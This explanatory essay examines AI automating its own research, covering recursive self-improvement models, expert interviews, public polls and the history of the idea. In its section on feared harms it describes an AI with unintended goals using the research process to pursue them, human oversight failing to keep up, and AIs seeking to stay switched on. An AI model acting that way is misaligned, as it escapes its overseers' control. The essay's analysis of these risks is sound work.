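# Why the risk of AI automating its own research is better understood by specialists than by the public

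## What is the automation of AI research, and why is it called a risk?

The automation of AI research, also called AI R&D automation in the technical literature, is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems by thinking up ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already use their own models this way. People worry that an AI system will help to build a more capable successor, which will do the same in turn, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). An intelligence explosion is the disputed scenario in which this loop speeds up until AI capability grows far faster than people can follow.

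People at frontier AI companies widely accept that automating AI research could matter enormously. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) observed in *When AI Builds AI* that almost nobody in many other circles has heard of the idea. Their report came out of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with company researchers, academics and officials.

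### What AI researchers do, and what AI does for them

Toner and colleagues roughly divide AI research work between two jobs, though no such breakdown is widely accepted. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas should get a share of the company's computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and assemble data. Suppose a scientist suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at arithmetic. An engineer trains a few small models with and without the new mix and compares their scores. Someone then has to judge whether the difference is real and whether it justifies trying the mix on a large model, which costs far more to train.

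AI took over parts of the engineering first. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents (systems that work through a task on their own) wrote and edited entire files. At the Georgetown workshop, a machine learning researcher said that a model took 30 minutes to do well-chosen tasks that would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Companies also use language models to filter training data and grade answers, which used to require a person's judgement.

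Choosing the direction of research is harder to automate, and progress on it is harder to measure. Toner and colleagues rank the work in levels, from engineering, through conducting experiments and proposing ideas, to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two levels. Outsiders might therefore see little sign of progress at those levels until shortly before full automation.

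Anyone can now try out the lower levels of this automation. Vincent Conitzer, an academic AI researcher and game theorist, did so as an ordinary user, as he describes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed, and one prompt without any details was enough. When he asked for improvements, the system tried and evaluated a series of changes, apparently with some success. The small model was still not very good, which did not surprise him given how much scale matters. His test is evidence that AI can carry out the steps, but he notes that it does not establish that AI can come up with radically new ideas.

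In late 2026, AI does a large and growing share of the work inside frontier AI companies. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. But no one has publicly demonstrated an AI system planning and building its successor without people.

### Good's argument and its modern form

The idea of the loop dates to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

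Good saw hope as well as danger in such a machine. He began by writing that humanity's survival depends on building one early. He also called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An essay on Gizmodo points out that most quotations leave out this condition.

Good's argument begins with a machine that already outclasses everybody. The modern version begins with something much more ordinary, and goes roughly like this:

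1. AI systems take over more and more research tasks, until they can do nearly all of them about as well as a capable human researcher.
2. A company can run many copies of such a system at once, so its research effort no longer depends on hiring.
3. The copies look for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips.
4. With better algorithms, the same chips can run more copies, or cleverer ones, and these join the search.
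5. If the added effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement, each round takes less time than the last.

The second step involves large numbers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 human researchers work on frontier AI. If models could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could produce the output of millions of such engineers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, estimates that the research effort of AI systems was growing about 25-fold a year on the trends of the time, compared with about 4 percent a year for humans.

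*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the loop as a research arrangement that can include AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment. The loop is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. None of the steps needs a program that rewrites its own code, which is how many people picture self-improvement.

Most of the technical dispute is about step 5, the step that Good covered with the word "unquestionably".

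### A worked example

80,000 Hours reduces that step to the question of whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, while keeping the number of chips constant, would at least double the algorithms' quality.

Let r be the number of doublings of software capability that come from each doubling of total research effort, counting all the effort spent so far. Suppose that AI does all the research, on fixed hardware, and that software twice as capable does research twice as fast. Each new doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, because improvements get harder to find. But the AI doing the work is also twice as fast. Divide the first by the second, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as its predecessor. If the first takes 12 months:

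| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

In the bottom row, AI does all the research and progress still dwindles, so someone can accept full automation without accepting acceleration. In the top row, the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to about 41 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case, where capability goes to infinity in finite time. No real process does that, so at least one assumption must fail before month 41, and the question is which one and how early.

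Limited hardware undermines the assumption that software twice as capable gets research done twice as fast. AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to conduct experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10 percent into final training runs. Twice as many researchers sharing the same machines cannot run twice as many experiments. If doubling capability raises effective research effort by only 41 percent (a factor of the square root of two), the r = 2 row no longer accelerates, and every doubling takes 12 months. Progress accelerates only if r multiplied by the responsiveness of research effort to capability exceeds one.

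Slow experiments limit how short the intervals can get. In the r = 2 row, the eighth doubling takes about a month, but large training runs take time, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. According to 80,000 Hours, this is why few people still find an overnight explosion plausible. An explosion over months is more plausible. Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought, whose model 80,000 Hours calls the most complete, estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one year.

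Fully automating AI research also requires research judgement, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. If only people have it, they must still do part of the work. If that part is a fifth of the work, research can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

One of the simplifications, that hardware stays fixed, errs in the other direction, because better AI earns money that buys more chips. 80,000 Hours considers this feedback loop better supported by evidence than the algorithmic one, though it would take years.

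### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and eight other economists have tried to quantify this. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is a product, like the one above. The return to research, multiplied by the response of research effort to AI capability and by the response of capability to better algorithms, must exceed one.

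They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at about 1, since algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. With these values, the condition holds if one more index point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

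AI seems to have delivered less than that so far. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey by Anthropic, its engineers estimated a fourfold gain from using Claude. That comes to about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent, and the economists think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. At that rate, in the worked example with chips and staff frozen, a 12-month doubling would be followed by one of about 16 months and then one of just under two years.

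This is the best quantitative case for the doubters, but it is shaky, as its nine authors acknowledge. They have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability. They also think that the response is rising, so an average over the past two years may understate the present. In a METR note (2026), two of the nine, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, consider the ways an acceleration could stall (too little data, too little computing power, or skills too narrow to carry over) and find no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

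Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", doubt the fast scenario for a different reason. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Toner and colleagues adapted two pictures of automated research from a post by Kapoor. One is Amdahl's law again, in which coding and experiments speed up but devising whole new research programmes does not, so the slow parts limit overall progress. In the other, an expanding pie, researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research might then move very fast with people still central to it. A better benchmark score does not refute this second picture, because the benchmark does not include the tasks that will matter next year.

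Likewise, people who expect an intelligence explosion can attribute a model's failure to poor tools that somebody will soon fix. The workshop participants kept talking past each other in this way, and Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. Still, the participants broadly agreed that such scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now.

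*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that even if ideas get harder to find and each improvement takes more work, progress can still speed up in calendar time if enough additional work happens in parallel and researchers share what they learn. But a speed-up doesn't prove that AI is accelerating its own research, because a company that buys far more computing power will also go faster.

Researchers also disagree about how a working loop would affect the world outside AI research. Research on algorithms happens on computers and its results are fairly easy to check, unlike work in medicine or manufacturing. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to easily checked tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Some of the Georgetown participants found it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research could do most other things too, while others expected each new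 field to need its own costly data and trial and error. If the second group is right, the effects on everyone else would come some time after AI research is automated, and governments could use that time.

### Weak and strong recursion

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). METR's note lists some people who use the term for any feedback from AI into AI development, some who reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth, and some who reserve it for full autonomy. RSI has been going on for years under the first definition, but nobody has shown that it has started under the third.

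In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes that the views are his own, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make more iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. It is strong when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as Ball knows has never happened. He reads the METR study of Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion, because the study measured progress on well-specified tasks and he suspects that people did most of the specifying.

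Ball has an obvious stake in his conclusion that governments should not ban the use of AI to improve AI. But he also thinks that handing control of AI development to AI is a bad idea, and he wants laws against it. He expects that, over the coming year or so, weak recursion could raise capabilities faster than anything has so far and make the top systems considerably more dangerous.

Weak and strong recursion can be hard to tell apart in practice. Conitzer describes a process in which AI does all the work and people only approve each step. At some point they no longer understand what they are approving, but they carry on because the AI argues that it is safe. This is still formally weak recursion because people approve each step. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk, and asks whether the judge will ever go against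 it. Because the distinction is hard to draw, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement to specify how much human involvement remains, and where.

### The harms that specialists fear

The first fear is that human oversight won't keep up with the research. Researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's models produce. As AI does more of the research, Toner and colleagues expect fewer results that people can read and less time to review them, while competition pushes every company to move fast. Mistakes would be harder to catch. More speculatively, an AI system with goals that its makers did not intend could use the research process to pursue them. Anthropic itself writes that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. This fear does not depend on r, because a company can lose track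 of its own research even if the pace stays constant.

The other fears do depend on speed. One is that dangers that were coming anyway, such as new biological weapons, drone swarms and tools for attacking computer networks, will arrive sooner and closer together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem by imagining the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, while people still think and parliaments still meet at their usual pace. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

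Automating AI research could also concentrate power. Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, a practice known as internal deployment. If research accelerates, the gap between what they have and what everybody else has could widen. Toner and colleagues think an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. A small technical lead over rival companies or governments could also become a very large one.

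Hyperdimensional weighs these dangers against the benefits. The same skills that make AI dangerous in biology could transform medicine, and companies rely on capable AI to monitor other AI systems and do safety research. A ban on weak recursion would also hinder that work.

In October 2026, Conitzer found that even people who worry about RSI professionally imagine different things. At an event of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, his working group had to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He sorts what people imagined into three levels. At the lowest, AI is a much more powerful version of today's and stays largely in the digital world. At the next, it acts directly in the physical world, with robots and factories,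 but still reasons in terms that people can follow. At the highest, it understands the world through concepts that people cannot grasp, and asking us for feedback would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. He knows of no good way to tell which level to expect, and the process may also stall.

Conitzer models the decision to start recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a game between two players. A player who starts RSI gains a benefit of 1, and each RSI process does the same expected damage to both players. If the damage is 1/4, both players start and both are better off. If the damage is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player gains by starting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. If the damage is 3/2, starting harms even the player who does it, so neither should start.

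That changes if the damage does not add up, for instance because a single process would ruin everything. With damage of 3/2, a player who expects the other to start loses 3/2 by holding back and only 1/2 by joining in. This is the familiar argument that the others will do it anyway. But if both hold back, neither loses anything, and neither has a reason to start. Conitzer compares the players to two tenants who both like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. They should be able to agree not to light any, and he suspects that habit, formed when the candles were small, is the main thing pushing them towards the worse outcome.

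## How differently do specialists, other AI researchers and the public see it?

Everyone in Conitzer's working group knew what recursive self-improvement was, even if they disagreed about when to start it. Other people's views on it are much harder to find out, because hardly any surveys cover it. Most surveys cover AI in general, and people cite the results as evidence on four separate questions: whether the public has heard that AI could build better AI, whether it understands how that would work, whether it worries about AI, and how high it ranks AI among other issues.

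How much people worry about AI doesn't always reflect how well they understand the risk of it automating its own research. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* may worry a great deal about AI without knowing that companies use it for research, while an engineer who works with coding agents all day may understand well how AI could help build better AI and not worry about it.

A survey's results also depend on which experts it reaches. Some "AI experts" train frontier models or study their dangers for a living, but most people who publish on machine learning do neither.

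### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the closest look at what specialists think. It draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

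Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Seven were found through a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Field and colleagues looked for disagreement, and asked participants to recommend people who saw things differently. But these methods were unlikely to reach someone who had never thought about automated AI research, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how many AI researchers know the argument. The paper's title page also refers to "leading researchers", but five of the nine academics were PhD students.

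The interviewers defined key terms such as "intelligence explosion" as they came up. They later asked how worried participants were about automated AI research compared with other AI risks, but didn't have them fill in a ranking. To make the charts, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude classify each person's position from anonymised transcripts, one at a time. Field alone worked out the themes, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

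The paper's main result differs between its abstract and its body. According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 participants (80 percent) identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In the body, Field and colleagues don't repeat that number and write only that most participants saw serious risks and that many saw it as the main driver of AI risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the paper's chart instead, and counts 14 of 25 (56 percent) who considered it a serious or primary risk.

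Neither paper explains the difference, but another of the abstract's numbers may offer a clue. The abstract says 17 of 25 participants expected companies to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. In the body, 10 of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this, and another six gave mixed answers. Those add up to 16, so perhaps the abstract counts mixed answers as agreement, both here and in the risk ranking, though this is a guess. The study supports little beyond "more than half of a small, hand-picked group", and its authors say they make no definitive claims about a consensus.

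In 18 of the transcripts, one reason participants gave was that automated AI research makes all the other AI risks worse. One company researcher called it "kind of like a superset worry relative to all the other ones". In 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in only six transcripts, as did the fear that people would lose their jobs or become irrelevant.

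If automating AI research multiplies other risks, ranking it against them is a little odd. Two researchers could hold the same beliefs and both fear an engineered virus most, yet one could rank automated AI research first because it would bring the virus sooner, while the other could rank the virus first.

Someone can rank the risk highly without expecting an explosion. In 16 transcripts, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. They most often mentioned computing power as a possible limit on progress. One researcher at a frontier company objected to the idea that "one day somebody will try it and get it working", and expected something much more gradual. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively. A larger group, mostly academics, didn't rule it out but wasn't very concerned about it.

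Company researchers and academics also disagreed about how hard it would be to automate AI research. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path through incremental improvements. Academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles. A PhD student argued that it is hard to train a model to have ideas that change the field, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will. A professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating his own PhD students' work. AI has progressed quickly in the year since these conversations, so some participants may have changed their minds.

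### AI researchers at large

The same PhD student told the interviewers, "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem". The largest survey of the field fits that impression, although it wasn't designed to test it.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed 99,516 people who had recently published articles on AI and analysed 4,260 responses. About three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The survey asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4 percent named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

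No category in the published results is about AI that builds AI. The closest are "speed" (1.6 percent), which covers the rapid development of ever larger models, and "advanced AI" (2 percent). If any respondents worried about automated research, the team must have filed their answers under something else.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that a few powerful voices have distorted the public debate. The 3.4 percent is weaker support for this than it looks, because the category is narrow and worries were so scattered that even the most common one got barely a tenth of the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting for the survey, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI, that is, whether it will do what people want.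 Adding the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to 12 percent at most, since one answer could count towards up to three categories. That is still a small minority, but it would have been the most common worry.

A question that asks for only one worry also misses any others. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and is certain that it will spread lies during elections, might well answer "misinformation". AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine learning authors, asks for probabilities instead, so its survey would record her concern about extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 percent of AI Impacts' respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. (Field also led the interviews,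 and "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) O'Donovan and colleagues object to such questions because they treat researchers as forecasters and conceal how uncertain they are. That is a reasonable complaint about the precise numbers, but researchers who rank a risk second or third are still worried about it.

The London survey is also old for this field. The team collected its answers in June and July 2024, before coding agents came into use at Anthropic. Researchers who didn't mention automated AI research may have had little reason to at the time.

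Respondents' views about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, made some difference to what worried them. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable. Around 5 percent of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't believe in AGI, who were much more likely to name hype as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who believes that has a good reason not to worry much about AI automating its own research.

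Specialists in automated research say that the public underestimates future AI, but many other AI researchers think that it overestimates current AI. Of the London respondents, 5.4 percent said that their biggest worry was non-experts misunderstanding AI, which is more than named existential risk. One complained that people don't recognise that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". The two groups could both be right, since one is talking about the future and the other about the present, but people who hear both claims from "AI experts" will have trouble seeing how.

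O'Donovan and colleagues started from a finding in the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed, and they think their results support it. The interviews suggest the opposite on at least one question, because researchers inside frontier companies saw the clearest path to automation. One explanation is that "closest to the technology" means different people in the two studies. Most of the London respondents are university researchers who publish on AI, and many have never seen a frontier model before its release.

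### Do AI researchers know the argument?

Field's earlier survey is the best attempt to measure what experts know rather than what they fear. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

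One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of it, but in his table the figure is at least 37 percent. The table shows that 63 percent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it. The table is probably more reliable. A third of the experts said they had, at most, heard of the alignment problem itself.

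AI is a large field, and safety isn't the only part of it that many AI researchers don't know. Forty-three percent were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, and 41 percent with Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

The experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts, but the same correlation would appear if people who found the early arguments silly had stopped reading. Overall, 77 percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 42 percent thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

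There is decent evidence that many AI researchers don't know the vocabulary of AI safety. But Field's list didn't include recursive self-improvement, so the survey doesn't show whether they know this particular argument. They could understand it without having come across the phrase "instrumental convergence".

### What the public has heard

Almost all US adults have heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 95 percent had heard at least a little about it. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 US adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026, 76 percent had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, and 5 percent nothing at all. The share who had come across at least a moderate amount was almost the same in the spring, at 78 percent.

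Pollsters do not appear to have asked people whether they have heard of recursive self-improvement, by name or by description, though a longer survey may include such a question. Toner and colleagues say that almost nobody in many other circles has heard of the idea. They are probably right, but this is their impression rather than a measurement.

The nearest thing to a test is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The pollsters surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They first described "expert-level AI", which works as well as skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, and then "superhuman AI", which greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. In describing superhuman AI, they told respondents that many AI researchers believe the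 step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, because the systems "could accelerate their own improvement".

Few respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The order of the published results suggests that they had read the description before answering. If so, they had seen the argument and didn't believe it. But the description was a single sentence in an online survey. It left out the thousands of copies, the experiments and the question of whether ideas get harder to find, so people could judge it by little except whether it sounded plausible.

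When shown lists of dangers, 59 percent of the same respondents called "systems improving without human permission" a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 64 percent said the same of superhuman AI "improving beyond human intervention". They responded similarly to the other dangers listed, and all six dangers of superhuman AI scored between 61 and 66 percent. Specialists single out self-improvement because it makes the other dangers worse, but these answers give no sign that the public sees that connection.

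Bryson Gillette also tested people's knowledge of current AI by asking which of various things it can already do. About a quarter scored high, and they were more worried about the risks and wanted stronger regulation. Among people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert, however, 46 percent supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, and the group's views tended to resemble those of low scorers. Polls that let people rate their own understanding should therefore be given little weight.

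A survey from Wisconsin bears more directly on the mechanism. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 US adults between 7 and 16 October 2025 whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Of these, 41.5 percent at least somewhat agreed, 33.3 percent at least somewhat disagreed, and the rest took neither side.

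That statement is loosely worded. Someone who takes it literally will find it hard to imagine AI running a research programme. But if somebody tells an AI agent to improve a language model and it spends the night trying out changes, it is in one sense only doing what a human told it to do. Read that way, the statement is compatible with all weak recursion. The survey's introduction had also just described generative AI as "a tool", which may have nudged people towards agreeing. At most, the result suggests that a large part of the public thinks of AI as something that waits for instructions.

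### Worry without priority

Polls show that many Americans are already worried about AI. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll of 1,004 registered voters, conducted from 28 February to 2 March 2026, in which 52 percent were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI development was "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to make sure that AI stays under human control.

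People may think AI is moving too fast because of layoffs, cheating at school or a nearby data centre, so the 64 percent should not be read as agreement with the specialists. One person in the article, a truck driver from Minnesota, was most worried about self-driving trucks.

The public also rarely treats AI as a priority, even when worried about it. The clearest evidence is a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). While 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

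Fewer than one in ten of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue. Of the 6 percent of all voters who did rank it that highly, only about two percentage points can have been people who thought extinction likely, so most must have chosen it for other reasons. Those who expected extinction but didn't rank AI as a top issue may still care about the risk. Voters could name only two issues, and someone may care a lot about a third, or see nothing that a vote could do about it. They also answered before the surge of attention that began later that summer.

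Perceived risk also seems to depend on who would be harmed. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.6 percent considered AI mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1 percent considered it that risky for themselves. Eom and colleagues found the same pattern for generative AI. Extinction would seem to threaten respondents as well as society, so people who gave different answers were presumably thinking of dangers to other people.

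These findings are hard to compare directly with the interviews, because Field and colleagues asked specialists to compare automated research with other AI risks, while The Argument's voters weighed AI as a whole against other political issues. Nobody has asked the public to rank automated research among AI risks, or asked the 25 researchers whether AI would decide their vote.

### More worried than the experts

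AI experts in general are much more cheerful about AI than the public, which suggests that the public would not worry more if it knew what they know. Pew surveyed over 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts, and its director of science and society research, Eileen Yam, discussed the results with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues also compared the researchers in their study, who came from around the world, with respondents to a 2023 survey of the British public.

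| | Experts or researchers | Public | Told by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about AI causing job losses | 25% | 56% | Wiblin |
| Would trust AI with important decisions | 51% | 13% | Wiblin |
| Think that AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Don't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% | O'Donovan and colleagues |

The British comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different countries and years. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that their British respondents didn't stand out on any major issue.

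The public expects roughly the same harms from AI as AI researchers do, but less benefit. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to pick AI's likely harms from a list, the researchers chose the same top three as the British public: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Automated AI research wasn't in either group's top three.

Even so, people can be both worried and optimistic about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Specialists who fear an intelligence explosion often belong to this group. They expect AI to become extremely capable, which is why they both take the danger seriously and expect it to cure diseases. A member of the public who thinks AI is mostly a nuisance that makes things up would look more negative in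 a poll, but would have no reason to fear AI automating its own research.

Experts also misjudge how often the public interacts with AI. In Pew's survey, nearly 80 percent of experts thought that people in the US interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27 percent of US adults said they do. Wiblin, who counts himself as an insider, said he was struck by how out of touch he and nearly everyone he talks to about AI are with the public. He shares the common fear that AI will weaken people's abilities and relationships, but it isn't his top concern.

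When Pew let people describe the main risks in their own words, many wrote about that fear. A schoolteacher worried that AI was replacing children's curiosity and critical thinking. Others worried about losing control of AI, and a notable share of them mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam thinks films had prepared people to fear AI long before chatbots existed, whereas no film had prepared them to fear smartphones.

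In films about AI, a machine turns on people, and how it became so capable hardly matters. A viewer can come away frightened of AI without having thought about research at all. It is also possible to understand how AI could speed up its own progress without being frightened by it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, told the reporters on the October 2026 poll that with AI, "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own". That is a fair summary of what specialists fear, but she said the speed didn't really bother her.

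## Why did the discussion begin and stay among specialists?

Most of the people who kept Good's argument alive after 1965 worked outside AI research. They included a science-fiction writer, an economist, a philosopher and a self-taught theorist, and they wrote mainly for readers already interested in the far future. Good hadn't made the idea easy for others to take up, because he had predicted that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody had come close by the time it ended.

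### Magazines and mailing lists

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, used the name "the Singularity" for the point at which machines surpass people and the old rules stop applying. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni*, a magazine of science and science fiction, as his first attempt at the subject in print. He later presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium, and *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with roots in the counterculture, ran a slightly different version. Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers had felt the idea's effects first, because they had to write specific stories about the future and could no longer see far into it.

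Vinge also predicted that critics of machine intelligence would get good press for a while, but that the idea of the Singularity would become commonplace as the event came closer. He thought radical ideas in general were spreading faster, taking about eighteen months to reach the wider culture instead of decades, but this one took far longer. He didn't expect public understanding to make much difference anyway. He argued that competition would keep the research going even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

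In the late 1990s, people discussed the idea on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. One member, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), claimed in *Re: seed AI* to have invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. He was replying to a man who had seen the term on a philosophy list and thought it was a flashy name for artificial life. In May 2000, Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a guide to building a self-improving AI, and asked readers to tell their friends and have those friends tell theirs.

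The phrase "recursive self-improvement" comes from the same circle. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits it to Yudkowsky's chapter in a 2007 academic book on artificial general intelligence, but the phrase is at least five years older. Yudkowsky sent the Extropians an abstract of that chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, in April 2002, and the abstract already used the phrase. He confirmed the earlier date in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006). Someone else may have used the phrase before him, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, says only that he popularised it.

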